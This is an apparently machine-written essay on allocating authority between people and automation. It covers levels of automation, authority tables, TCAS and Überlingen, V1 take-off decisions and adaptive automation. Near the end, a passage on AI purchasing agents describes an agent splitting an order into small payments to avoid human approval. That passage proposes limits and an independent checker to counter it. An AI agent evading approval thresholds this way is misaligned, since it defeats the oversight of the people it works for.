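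They sorted the functions into observing, orienting (interpreting the observations), deciding and acting, which closely resemble the four stages. Each category has its own scale, from 1, where a person does the work alone, to 8, where the computer does it and either shows people nothing or doesn't let them change anything. On the scale for acting, the computer needs approval at level 3 and gives people time to veto the action at levels 4 and 5. At levels 6 and 7 it acts first, but people can override it afterwards.

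Someone who knows the function then fills in a questionnaire, which has 35 questions for deciding functions. Some of the answers determine a trust limit, the highest level of automation that people would trust. They cover, for example, whether programmers can foresee every case and whether a person could tell when to override the computer. The other answers determine a cost–benefit limit, based on factors such as the amount of code and how quickly somebody must respond. Engineers design the function to the lower of the two limits.

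The first version of the questionnaire combined all the answers into one result. The team split it because a function can be worth automating even though nobody would trust the automation, or the other way round. The ratings for a pad abort, which means calling off a launch and rescuing the crew while the rocket is still on the ground, show why this matters:

| Function | Trust limit | Cost–benefit limit | Level to design |
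|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for a reason to abort | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluating the situation | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Deciding whether to abort | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Carrying out the abort | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

Monitoring would be worth automating almost completely, but limited trust keeps it at level 4, where the computer displays all the information and highlights what is relevant. To raise the level, engineers would have to build trust through tests and training rather than make the software cheaper. Averaging the limits set by cost and trust would hide the fact that trust is the constraint.

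The team rated 137 functions. Those used during ascent have an average level of about 5.5 and those used in orbit about 4.2, which makes sense because people have much less time to respond during ascent. Proud and colleagues also report that deciding functions tend to get the lowest levels, but their list of results does not support this. Deciding functions average higher than observing functions both before launch (4.9 versus 4.0) and during ascent (5.7 versus 4.0).

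Of the 30 observing functions, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than 29 separate judgements. The team had not yet calibrated the calculation, so a result of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale. The team advised engineers to use the results mainly to see which functions lean towards more automation.

A level also doesn't distinguish an astronaut from a flight controller on the ground, since both count as "the human". The team planned to add questions about how authority is divided between them, a division that an authority table would record from the start. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes FLOAAT, a function-specific tool that NASA later created for its Crew Exploration Vehicle.

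### What people and machines need from each other

Even a well-chosen level gives designers little idea of what to put on the operator's screen. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for working this out, called interdependence analysis. Designers break a job into small tasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each one requires. They then consider different arrangements, each with one performer and one or more supporters, and give everyone a colour for each requirement.

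| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours show where help is necessary and where it is merely useful. For each kind of help they decide to support, designers work out who must be able to observe, predict and direct what. In one example, a robot can avoid obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it can drive over one. A person can help only if she can see the obstacle, the robot reliably asks her before it proceeds, and her answer changes what it does. In System B, the nurse would need to see the pump's rate, know when the infusion will end and be able to change it.

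Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap and open the valve. They had five attempts at each job, and every signal was delayed by at least half a second. DARPA also limited how much data the teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots.

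The analysis showed that the operator could recognise the hose easily and the robot could not recognise it at all. The team therefore wrote no recognition software. Instead, the operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot used the virtual hose's position to plan its steps. The operator and the robot were both rated yellow for positioning the hand, so the team let either do it.

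The team came first of 26, with 52 of 60 possible points to the runner-up's 39. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but not that it caused the victory, because the teams also differed in skill and software. For example, the team had put a lot of work into its walking algorithm after the analysis showed that the operator could do little to help the robot balance.

In the contest, the operator gave 99% of the arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling the joints individually. Without that 1%, the team would have failed three of its five attempts with the hose. An index based on how often people use a power would have given joint control almost no weight.

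### Comparing allocations in a simulation

A table can show that a nurse has to monitor a pump, but not how much work this will be. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that included Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh tried to estimate such effects by simulation. Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the group's final report to NASA, compares four ways of dividing the work of an airliner's descent and approach between a pilot and the automation:

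- In the highly automated arrangement, instructions from air traffic control go straight into the flight management system, which works out the route and the descent. No airline had this when the group did the work.
- In the mostly automated one, the pilot receives the instructions and programs the system.
- In the mixed one, the system follows the route, but the pilot sets the altitude and speed on a control panel.
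- In the mostly manual one, the pilot sets the heading on the panel too, and the autopilot only holds the values.

The group divided the work into 21 functions at several levels of detail, from landing safely down to controlling the airspeed. A simulated pilot then flew a normal descent and several difficult ones, such as one that air traffic control ordered late. The group defined eight kinds of measure, and the table gives results for three of them.

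| Arrangement | Pilot's actions per flight | Functions that one party performs entirely | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 3 |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 2 |
| Mixed | 902 | 14 of 21 (67%) | 1 |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 16 of 21 (76%) | 0 |

The first measure estimates workload, and the second measures coherence, or how far each party has a clear role instead of scattered pieces of work. A mismatch occurs when the automation has the authority to perform a function but the pilot is responsible for it. Each mismatch creates extra work because the pilot has to monitor the automation. For example, when the flight management system controls the route, the pilot has to check its progress and confirm which point it is flying to.

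The mixed arrangement is worse than the mostly manual one on all three measures, although simulated flights varied so much that the difference in actions may not be reliable. The mostly automated arrangement needs about as many actions as the highly automated one, but it has a clearer division of roles and one fewer mismatch. On these measures, the choice is therefore between mostly automated and mostly manual flight, and a designer has to decide whether saving about 230 actions is worth two mismatches. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) recommends examining the measures together because improving one can worsen another.

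These results depend on the model. No human pilot took part, and the group assumed that the certified autopilot was responsible for controlling heading, airspeed and vertical speed. If the pilot were responsible for these as well, every arrangement would have three more mismatches, but the differences between the arrangements would stay the same.

The simulations also suggest that mismatches could be most dangerous when the pilot is busy. When the group limited how many things the simulated pilot could do at once, the pilot usually dropped monitoring first, especially in the more automated arrangements. This happened because the group had given monitoring a low priority. That assumption about people is plausible, but only an experiment with real pilots could confirm it.

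In System B, the nurse's responsibility for the running pump is the same kind of mismatch. If the hospital and the manufacturer took responsibility for the pump delivering the dose correctly, she would be responsible only for the dose itself, though the pump would do as much as before.

### Nuclear plants and AI-assisted research

According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods for allocating functions still start by comparing what people and machines are good at, as Fitts and colleagues did, and consider cost and regulations afterwards. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is working on alternative methods for nuclear power plants whose owners want to cut costs with digital technology.

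Kovesdi (2023), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization*, describes a table that closely resembles an authority table. Analysts put situations in the rows and functions in the columns, then mark which functions each situation calls for. They can also add who performs each function, but the table does not record, for example, who may veto it.

The laboratory's researchers have used a related tool, the decision ladder, which diagrams the information and decisions that lead to an action, for a major safety-related upgrade at an American plant. They drew ladders for the decisions that licensed operators would make during particular disturbances affecting the upgraded systems. They then used the ladders to work out how well operators had to perform certain safety-critical manual actions for the new design to pass its evaluation. A level of automation would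 not have provided such criteria, because it does not specify what manual work remains.

AI-assisted science has a similar problem. Developers often give AI agents titles such as "planner" or "critic", which suggest what an agent does but not what it may decide. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that a critic may find a flaw without having the authority to stop the work. Their 9A framework therefore separates activities, the actors who perform them and the authority over important decisions. They apply it to three existing systems:

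| System | What the AI does | What the human researcher decides |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | A lead agent directs discussions among other agents | The research objective, and any change of direction |
| AutoResearchClaw | Agents carry out a research project stage by stage | Whether to continue at certain checkpoints |
| Co-Scientist | Agents generate and rank hypotheses | Which hypotheses to test in the laboratory |

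A coarse scale might give all three systems the same level, because in each one AI does much of the research and a person makes important decisions. Yet a researcher using Co-Scientist chooses from a list the agents made, while one using AutoResearchClaw can stop the project at a checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues warn that whoever selects the options can shape a decision without having the right to make it. For example, a researcher who reads only the top ten hypotheses is in practice choosing among those ten, despite having formal authority over the full list.

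An authority table can show this if it has separate rows for ranking the hypotheses and for choosing one. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether research groups that use it work better, but Zheng and colleagues explain how to test a particular arrangement. To find out whether a critic agent improves research, for example, one could compare a system with and without it, using the same model and total computing budget. Otherwise the extra computing alone might explain any improvement.

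### Whether functions can change hands like parts

Critics object that a table treats functions as interchangeable parts, as if a designer could move one from the human column to the machine column without changing the rest. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that automating a task changes the work that remains. They thought designers should ask how people and automation can work together, not just who does what.

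For example, while preparing for the robot contest, the team recorded the movements for grasping and lifting the hose and had the robot replay them. The operator could no longer check the grasp, the robot could not check it either, and the attempts often failed. The team then let the operator step through the recording, but she still had to start again after any error. In the final version, she could pause, change, repeat or skip each movement. During the contest, half of the 50 recordings ran without any intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all of them.

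The flight simulation supports the same conclusion. The pilot performed more actions on average in the mixed arrangement than in the mostly manual one, although the automation did more of the flying. Programming and monitoring the automation took more actions than the automation saved.

The objection is decisive against a table that somebody fills in once and changes one cell at a time, but much weaker against one that designers revise after every change. Johnson and colleagues accept the objection and make such revision part of their method, and the Georgia Tech model adds the monitoring that each allocation creates. However, designers can only record effects they have thought of. The robot team's table showed that the robot could not verify its grasp, but the team automated the movement anyway and discovered the consequences by trial.

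Some of the effects appear only after months or years. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, argue that whoever allocates functions should also consider which skills the allocation will leave people with. They cite four experiments with 3,562 participants in which generative AI improved people's performance on professional tasks, but the gains did not consistently last when they later worked alone. If System B suggests every dose, the nurses who use it may gradually lose the ability to work one out, while the table would still correctly show that they have the authority to reject a suggestion. Trifonov and Levit therefore recommend recording people's competence separately from their authority.

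Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, reject most partial automation. They argue that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with leftover tasks that don't make a coherent job. They also criticize scales of automation for describing the possible divisions of work without providing a way to choose among them. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, a person should keep control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability. Until then, the sensors that automation would use can give the person better information. For example, a car could display its distance from the vehicle in front instead of controlling the speed.

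Designers can follow this principle only if they know what counts as one task. Young and Stanton accept traction control, which stops a car's wheels from spinning, because it automates a limited sub-task completely. But it also automates only part of driving. Similarly, System B's pump could count as complete automation of the infusion or partial automation of the treatment. Hancock notes that some designers take nearly the opposite view and would not hand over any task completely, so that the operator keeps a general picture of the work. Both views concern whether the work left to people forms a sensible job, which nobody can judge without first listing that work.

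### How finely to divide the work

Any count based on a table's rows depends on how finely its author divides the work, as does the percentage of automated functions. The Georgia Tech group acknowledged this weakness in its measure of coherence but defended using the measure to compare allocations within one model.

The entries depend less than the counts on how tasks are divided into rows. Splitting a row whose parts have the same holders repeats the entries, so the table still shows who may stop the pump. A row that is too broad does more damage. If System B's table had a single row for "giving the drug", the pharmacist would appear to have a veto over the infusion, and nobody would notice that the pump starts before she can use it.

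A practical rule is to split a function wherever a power or responsibility changes hands, and to stop when further splitting would only repeat the entries. Starting the pump therefore has its own row, because the nurse can take back control once the infusion is running but not between approving the dose and the start. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend enough detail to separate important judgements, but not so much that arrangements become hard to compare.

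Applying the rule still takes some judgement. Two analysts may disagree about whether holding a rate includes responding to a blocked tube, but they can settle this by asking who would respond. In contrast, no fact about the hospital could settle whether it has five functions or six.

### Large tables

Detailed tables quickly become unwieldy. If NASA's 137 functions each had six powers and a responsible person, the table would have 959 entries for normal conditions alone. If each questionnaire had 35 questions, one person would have to give 4,795 answers to rate every function, and the team recommended averaging several people's results. Proud and colleagues admit that this can be tiring. Tired people may well give careless answers, so a longer analysis is not necessarily more accurate.

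One solution is to analyse in detail only the functions that matter most. Kovesdi describes a framework in which analysts first define the main functions and the jobs that a new technology would affect, then find the tasks with the highest safety or economic risk, and use the detailed methods only on those. In System B, the hospital might study the dose and the pump closely and describe the sorting of alarms in a single line.

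Analysts who list only the critical functions must judge what is critical before they have done the detailed analysis. They could leave out a system like MCAS, which Boeing had presented as a modification of an existing system. The first, rough table should therefore include every function and record at least who decides, who acts and who can take back control. Analysts should look again at any function whose limits or powers change.

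Tables for different systems are also hard to compare because, like profiles, they must use the same list of functions. A hospital and an aircraft have few functions in common. Two hospitals could share a list, although each would have some blank rows. Analysts could then compare specific functions, such as whether a pharmacist in each hospital can stop a dose before it reaches the patient, but they could not use the tables to determine which hospital is more automated overall.

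A task-by-task table also does not predict how well people will perform. Older methods of allocating functions had the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning note that Fitts and colleagues called for research to supply the necessary data on human performance, and that a review nearly 35 years later still found the methods hard to apply. David Kaber proposes building more detailed models of how people work with automation, covering teamwork and trust as well as how people process information. Jamieson and Skraaning strongly support this, though they disagree with Kaber about levels of automation. Idaho National Laboratory has also begun a systematic review of allocation methods, *Function Allocation* (2025), to find methods that give designers more than descriptions of roles.

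Until such models exist, designers can test the parts of a table that worry them. Kovesdi recommends putting operators in a full-scale control room simulator and measuring their workload, awareness and performance under different allocations. The hospital could run a similar, smaller test by having a nurse approve a wrong dose in a training room and timing how long the pharmacist takes to cancel it.

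## How authority changes with circumstances

The authority table for System B covered only normal conditions. If the patient's heart stopped during an infusion, the hospital would probably let any doctor in the room change the dose at once, so the pharmacist would lose the veto and the nurse would no longer decide. The functions stay the same, but the table needs a second set of entries, and everyone has to know which set applies.

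### Sharing and trading control

A person and a machine share control of a function when both act at the same time, and trade control when they hand the function back and forth so that only one has it at any moment. Toshiyuki Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes three forms of sharing. The machine can extend the person's abilities, as power steering does. It can relieve the person of some effort, as when a lane-keeping system applies a light force to the steering wheel. Or the two can divide the function, as when the driver steers and the car controls the speed.

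Inagaki's example of trading is an airliner's navigation, which has a sideways part and a vertical part:

| Phase of flight | Sideways navigation | Vertical navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Pilots | Pilots |
| Climb | Often pilots | Often automation |
| Cruise | Often automation | Often automation |
| Descent and landing | Pilots may take back one of the two | Pilots may take back one of the two |

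If designers had to assign each part to either the human or the machine for the whole flight, they would have four options, none of which Inagaki considers practical. So even a correct profile of the cockpit may describe only one phase of the flight.

### Who starts the change

Researchers call automation adaptable if a person starts the change in authority, as when a pilot switches on the autopilot. They call it adaptive if the machine starts the change, for example after it detects an emergency, infers a high workload from the operator's heart rate, or predicts from a model that the operator will soon have too much to do.

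A rule fixed in advance can also force a change in authority. In another of Inagaki's examples, a crew has programmed an automatic landing when strong winds force air traffic control to switch them to a different runway. That runway lacks the equipment automatic landings need, so the pilots must fly the approach by hand. Changes forced by a rule overlap with changes started by a machine, because a machine usually applies a rule its designers wrote. For the people involved, being able to predict a change matters more than which category it falls into.

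The main argument for letting the machine start a change in authority is that people have the least attention to spare for instructing an aid when they need it most, as William Rouse pointed out in 1988. The experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide for themselves when to use automation. In another, their choices worked less well than the computer's if the workload could change abruptly. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to.

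Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that changed during the work. On average, this kind of automation lowered workload by about 0.50 standard deviations and improved task performance by 0.35 and safety-related measures by 0.30, compared with manual control or fixed automation. Some of this benefit may come from having any automation at all, since the comparison includes manual control. The averages also combine changes started by people and by machines, so they can't show who should start them. When machines started the changes, the gains were largest if the machine responded to the operator's state and smallest if it responded to poor performance. Some operators worried that they would lose control whenever they made a mistake.

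### The edge of the operational design domain

A person has to take over when a car at SAE Level 3 reaches the edge of its operational design domain, so the domain also works as a rule for trading control. The car can signal for a takeover well before a motorway exit because the exit is on the map, but lane markings may disappear without warning.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 features that drive on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. After asking the driver to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping by itself, unless there is a severe failure. At top speed it travels about 360 metres in that time. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower if they were holding a device such as a phone.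 Ten seconds seems ample for an average driver, but slower drivers need more time, and a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet understand the traffic.

Pilots often have more training than drivers and more time to respond to a warning. According to *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), the collision-avoidance system TCAS issues instructions to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and pilots should respond within five seconds. A ground-collision warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before impact, but a warning in a car may come only a few seconds before a crash. A handover that works in a cockpit may therefore fail in a car.

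### An engine failure during take-off

Even professionals can have too little time. If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either stop or take off and land later. The standard rule is to stop if the airliner is below a speed called V1, which the crew works out for each flight, and otherwise to continue.

Under the US definition quoted in Code7700's *Rethinking V1* (2021), V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as braking, if the aircraft is to stop within the available distance. The pilot has to decide before then, so V1's common name, "decision speed", is slightly misleading. Inagaki gives the pilot one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and pull back the throttles. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

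Inagaki calculated the expected loss from each way of deciding what to do after an alert. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the best way changes with speed. Suppose 20% of alerts are false. The computer stops the aircraft after every alert. The pilot can recognise false alerts and decides correctly nine times in ten, but one time in ten hesitates and stops too late.

| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
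|---|---|---|
| Loss from stopping for a false alert | 1 | 5 |
| Loss from stopping too late | 0 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the computer decides | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Expected loss if the pilot decides | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

Far below V1, enough runway remains that hesitating is harmless, and the pilot's judgement prevents needless stops. Just below V1, hesitating could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. With these numbers, the computer is the better choice just below V1 if pilots hesitate after more than 1% of alerts. If 60% of alerts were false, that threshold would rise to 3%.

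Inagaki's proof has the same pattern. The pilot should have authority at speeds far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation. Neither a fully automatic system nor a pilot who always decides is best at every speed.

In 1999, Inagaki and two colleagues found that trading authority led to more accurate decisions than improving the display did. A pilot has to interpret an "Engine failure" message, because it means stop if it appears before V1 and continue if it appears after. The improved displays showed "Abort" or "Go" instead.

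The proof covers engine failures but not the other things that can go wrong during take-off. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* gives a 2017 MD-83 accident as an example of a crew being right to stop above V1. The aircraft could not take off because its elevator, the surface that raises the nose, had jammed. A computer that enforced the standard rule of continuing above V1 would have kept the aircraft accelerating. Designers could let the computer decide only after engine failures, but it would then have to distinguish them from other emergencies.

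Crews also divide this authority among themselves. Code7700's *Abort Authority* describes airlines where the captain always controls engine power during take-off, even if the first officer is flying. The captain can then act immediately, but loses time if the first officer notices the problem first. At other operators, the first officer may control the power without having authority to stop the take-off, which can cause confusion. The aircraft's automation level would be the same under each policy.

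### Whether a person should always have the final say

Charles Billings argued for human-centred automation, in which people keep final authority over machines. One good reason for this is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Another is that people have to keep watching a computer that can take control but may fail, in addition to doing their other work.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, tested the principle on a car whose driver has not reacted to hard braking by the vehicle in front. The car can either warn the driver or brake by itself. A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

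P(prevented by warning) = P(car detects the danger) × P(car detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds in time).

Automatic braking needs only the first two, so it prevents at least as many of these accidents, even if the car's sensors are imperfect. But both systems also react when there is no danger, and a needless emergency stop is worse than a needless warning because another car may hit the vehicle from behind.

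Whether the car should brake or warn the driver therefore depends on how often real danger occurs. Suppose the car checks the road a million times while the driver is not braking, and ten of those situations are dangerous. The car has a 99% chance of detecting danger and a 99% chance of detecting that the driver is not braking, and drivers respond to 70% of warnings in time. Automatic braking would prevent 9.8 accidents and warnings 6.9. If the car also mistakes one safe situation in a thousand for a dangerous one, it will brake needlessly about 990 times. Automatic braking would prevent 2.9 more accidents than warnings, but it would do more harm overall if more than about one in 340 of those needless stops caused an equally serious crash.

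The car could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but waiting is a bigger problem for warnings than for automatic action because drivers need time to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that safety may require machines to take authority from people, even in human-centred systems.

They also consider a driver who is about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The car could stiffen the steering wheel, so that the driver can still turn it with more force, or it could ignore the driver's steering for a while. Boeing's limit on banking resembles the first option, and Airbus's resembles the second.

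In 2005, Inagaki proposed a compromise that lets a machine act without an order in an emergency if the operator has approved such actions beforehand. The operator has the final say over the rule but not over each use of it. This answers part of the objection, although it works better for a pilot who has trained with the system than for a driver who hasn't read the manual.

### Two authorities over one function

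On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same height, about 36,000 feet, towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, which selects opposite manoeuvres for the two aircraft. A controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping them apart. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

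| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | – |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew start to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew follow it |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | – |
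| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either TCAS or the controller alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. TCAS had told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it by following the controller. The aircraft collided when the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

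The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS had advised it, but he did not notice the message. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the crash but could not reach him because of a telephone fault.

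The BFU also found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In October 2002 it recommended that pilots should have to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller told them. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* dates the international rule change to November 2003. The current British text, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also moves responsibility:

| Circumstance | Who selects the climb or descent | Who is responsible for separation |
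|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Controller | Controller |
| TCAS only warns of traffic | Controller | Controller |
| TCAS advises a manoeuvre | TCAS, unless following it would endanger the aircraft | No longer the controller, once the aircraft departs from its clearance or the crew report the advice |
| The crew report that they are following the controller's clearance again | Controller | Controller, after acknowledging the report |

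Another rule, the CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, keeps the pilot in command responsible throughout for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

A good reason to prefer TCAS is that its information is more accurate and current than the controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, as FlightGlobal reported. The rule also works if the controller has not heard about the TCAS advice, because the crew must ignore any contrary instruction.

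People do not always follow a clear rule. David Learmount reported another case in which a Boeing 767 climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS had advised a descent. It missed an Airbus by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. In a safety bulletin, *SIB 2013-11R1*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency warned that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard TCAS if they thought they could see the other aircraft. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes the opposite mistake, in which crews ignored controllers after only a traffic warning, when the controller still had authority.

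Inagaki put TCAS at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it suggests a manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out. A pilot at level 4 may ignore the suggestion, but the new rule requires pilots to follow it in nearly all cases. The rule changed neither the software nor the pilot's job of flying the manoeuvre, so the rest of the level 4 description still seems to fit.

### A machine that takes control only in an emergency

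With TCAS, a person normally has to carry out the machine's choice, but some combat aircraft have an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can act by itself. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system first warns the pilot to pull up. It takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre only if the pilot does not pull up forcefully. Inagaki describes this as a move from level 4 to level 6.

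The warning systems on airliners leave the manoeuvre to the pilots. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia when its ground warning sounded. The pilots pulled up and applied full thrust, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft and reduce lift, and the plane hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that an automatic system could have prevented the crash by retracting the speed brakes, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting them out at full thrust. Such a system would only complete what the pilots were already trying to do, so it would not need authority over the flight path.

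### Control by time and by harm

Emergencies are brief, so an average over time may barely reflect who controls them. Suppose a machine has control for 9,990 of 10,000 hours and people handle the other 10, all of them emergencies. The machine's share of the time is 99.9%. If we weight each hour by its expected harm, the machine's share depends on how dangerous emergencies are compared with normal operation.

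| Expected harm in an emergency hour, compared with a normal hour | Machine's share |
|---|---|
| The same | 9,990 / 10,000 = 99.9% |
| 100 times as much | 9,990 / 10,990 = 90.9% |
| 1,000 times as much | 9,990 / 19,990 = 50.0% |
| 10,000 times as much | 9,990 / 109,990 = 9.1% |

An automatic ground-collision avoidance system may fly the aircraft for only a few seconds in thousands of hours, but the pilot's life depends on it during those seconds.

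The weights must be based on the harm at stake before anyone responds. If they were based on the harm that remains afterward, a crew that handled emergencies well would reduce the weight of those hours, and so its own measured share of control. Any weights based on expected harm also depend on how dangerous conditions are, so the machine's share could fall just because the weather got worse.

### Levels as sets of permitted actions

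In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) define each level of automation by the actions the machine may take. They treat driving as a game in which the machine chooses from its permitted actions, while the driver and the traffic make moves it cannot control. Software then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the driver and traffic do. If there is none, the designers can give the machine more actions and search again.

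This definition separates what a machine may ever do from what it may do now. In their example, a car follows another along a single lane, and the machine has three modes:

- In nominal mode it accepts the driver's acceleration.
- In advisory mode it prompts the driver to check the distance again.
- In intervention mode it overrides the driver and brakes.

The mode depends on the gap to the car in front, measured as the time needed to cover it, and on the time until a collision at the current speeds. The example limits are 1.5 and 2 seconds. In one step of a simulated drive, the driver chose to accelerate and the machine braked instead.

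Dominance also applies to sets of actions. A machine that may warn and brake ranks above one that may only warn, but it cannot be ranked against one that may warn and steer.

The safety guarantee holds only if the driver behaves as the model predicts. Hajnorouzi and colleagues used a simulated driver, reduced to 13 states, and did not test real people. Their safety condition required only that the car never overtake the one in front. In two of the three steps in nominal mode in their sample results, the car's acceleration differs from the driver's choice, which the definition of that mode does not allow. The example shows that designers can calculate which permissions a machine needs, but not that these three modes would be safe on a road.

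### AI agents whose permissions depend on risk

The same distinction is useful for AI agents. A company could give a purchasing agent one set of tools but let its permissions depend on the payment:

| Circumstance | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, under €100 | Pay | Reviews payments afterwards |
| New supplier, or €100 or more | Propose the payment | Approves or refuses |
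| Supplier has just changed its bank details | Nothing | Checks with the supplier by telephone |

The three rows would get different ratings on Feng and colleagues' scale, as the e-mail agent's three functions did, but here only the circumstances differ, not the function. If 98% of payments are small, the agent acts alone in nearly all cases, but a person may still decide how most of the money is spent.

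An agent could avoid needing approval for a €450 order by splitting it into five payments of €90, so the company should also limit the daily total. The agent should not be the only judge of risk, because if it misreads a fraudulent invoice as routine, it will also conclude that it needs no approval. A separate program that checks the amount and the bank details can apply the limits without relying on the agent's judgement.

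Permissions can also change for reasons that have little to do with risk. For example, users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval as they gain experience. Automatic approval for a whole session covers deleting a database as well as correcting a typo, unless other limits apply.

### The costs of moving authority

Every change of authority is one more thing for people to keep track of. In 1992 the pilots of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, so their entry commanded a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The crew did not notice until the last moment, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

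Two years later at Nagoya, a pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not cancel it correctly, and he kept trying to descend while the autopilot commanded a climb. Each countered the other's input more and more strongly until the aircraft stalled. A person therefore needs to be able to take back control as well as know the mode.

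A machine can also hand over a problem too late. In 1985 an engine failed on a Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust by lowering a wing, without making clear to the crew how much it was correcting. When the captain switched it off and took over authority, the aircraft was already close to going out of control. It rolled and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

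Frequent changes of authority cause trouble even if each one is sensible. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between a person and a machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. A machine that takes and returns control at a single threshold can alternate in this way whenever a measurement hovers around that threshold. To prevent this, designers can require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it. Hajnorouzi and colleagues' controller uses a separate condition to decide that the danger is over, which could also prevent rapid switching.

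Unpredictable changes also affect whether people act. Johnson notes that someone who expects the automation to handle a problem may fail to take over when it doesn't. She recommends that systems show who is in control and why, and let people override them quickly. The override would need exceptions where a delay or a wrong choice could be fatal, as might be the case near V1.

Inagaki illustrates the danger with adaptive cruise control. A car is following vehicle A when vehicle C cuts in between them. The driver may think the system has detected C and will slow down, while it is still keeping its distance from A. To find such cases, designers can list every combination of the vehicle the system is following and the vehicle the driver thinks it is following. If the system may be following A, C or nothing, and the driver believes it is following A or C, there are six combinations, and the driver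 is wrong in four of them. In each of those four, the driver may rely on the system to brake when it won't.
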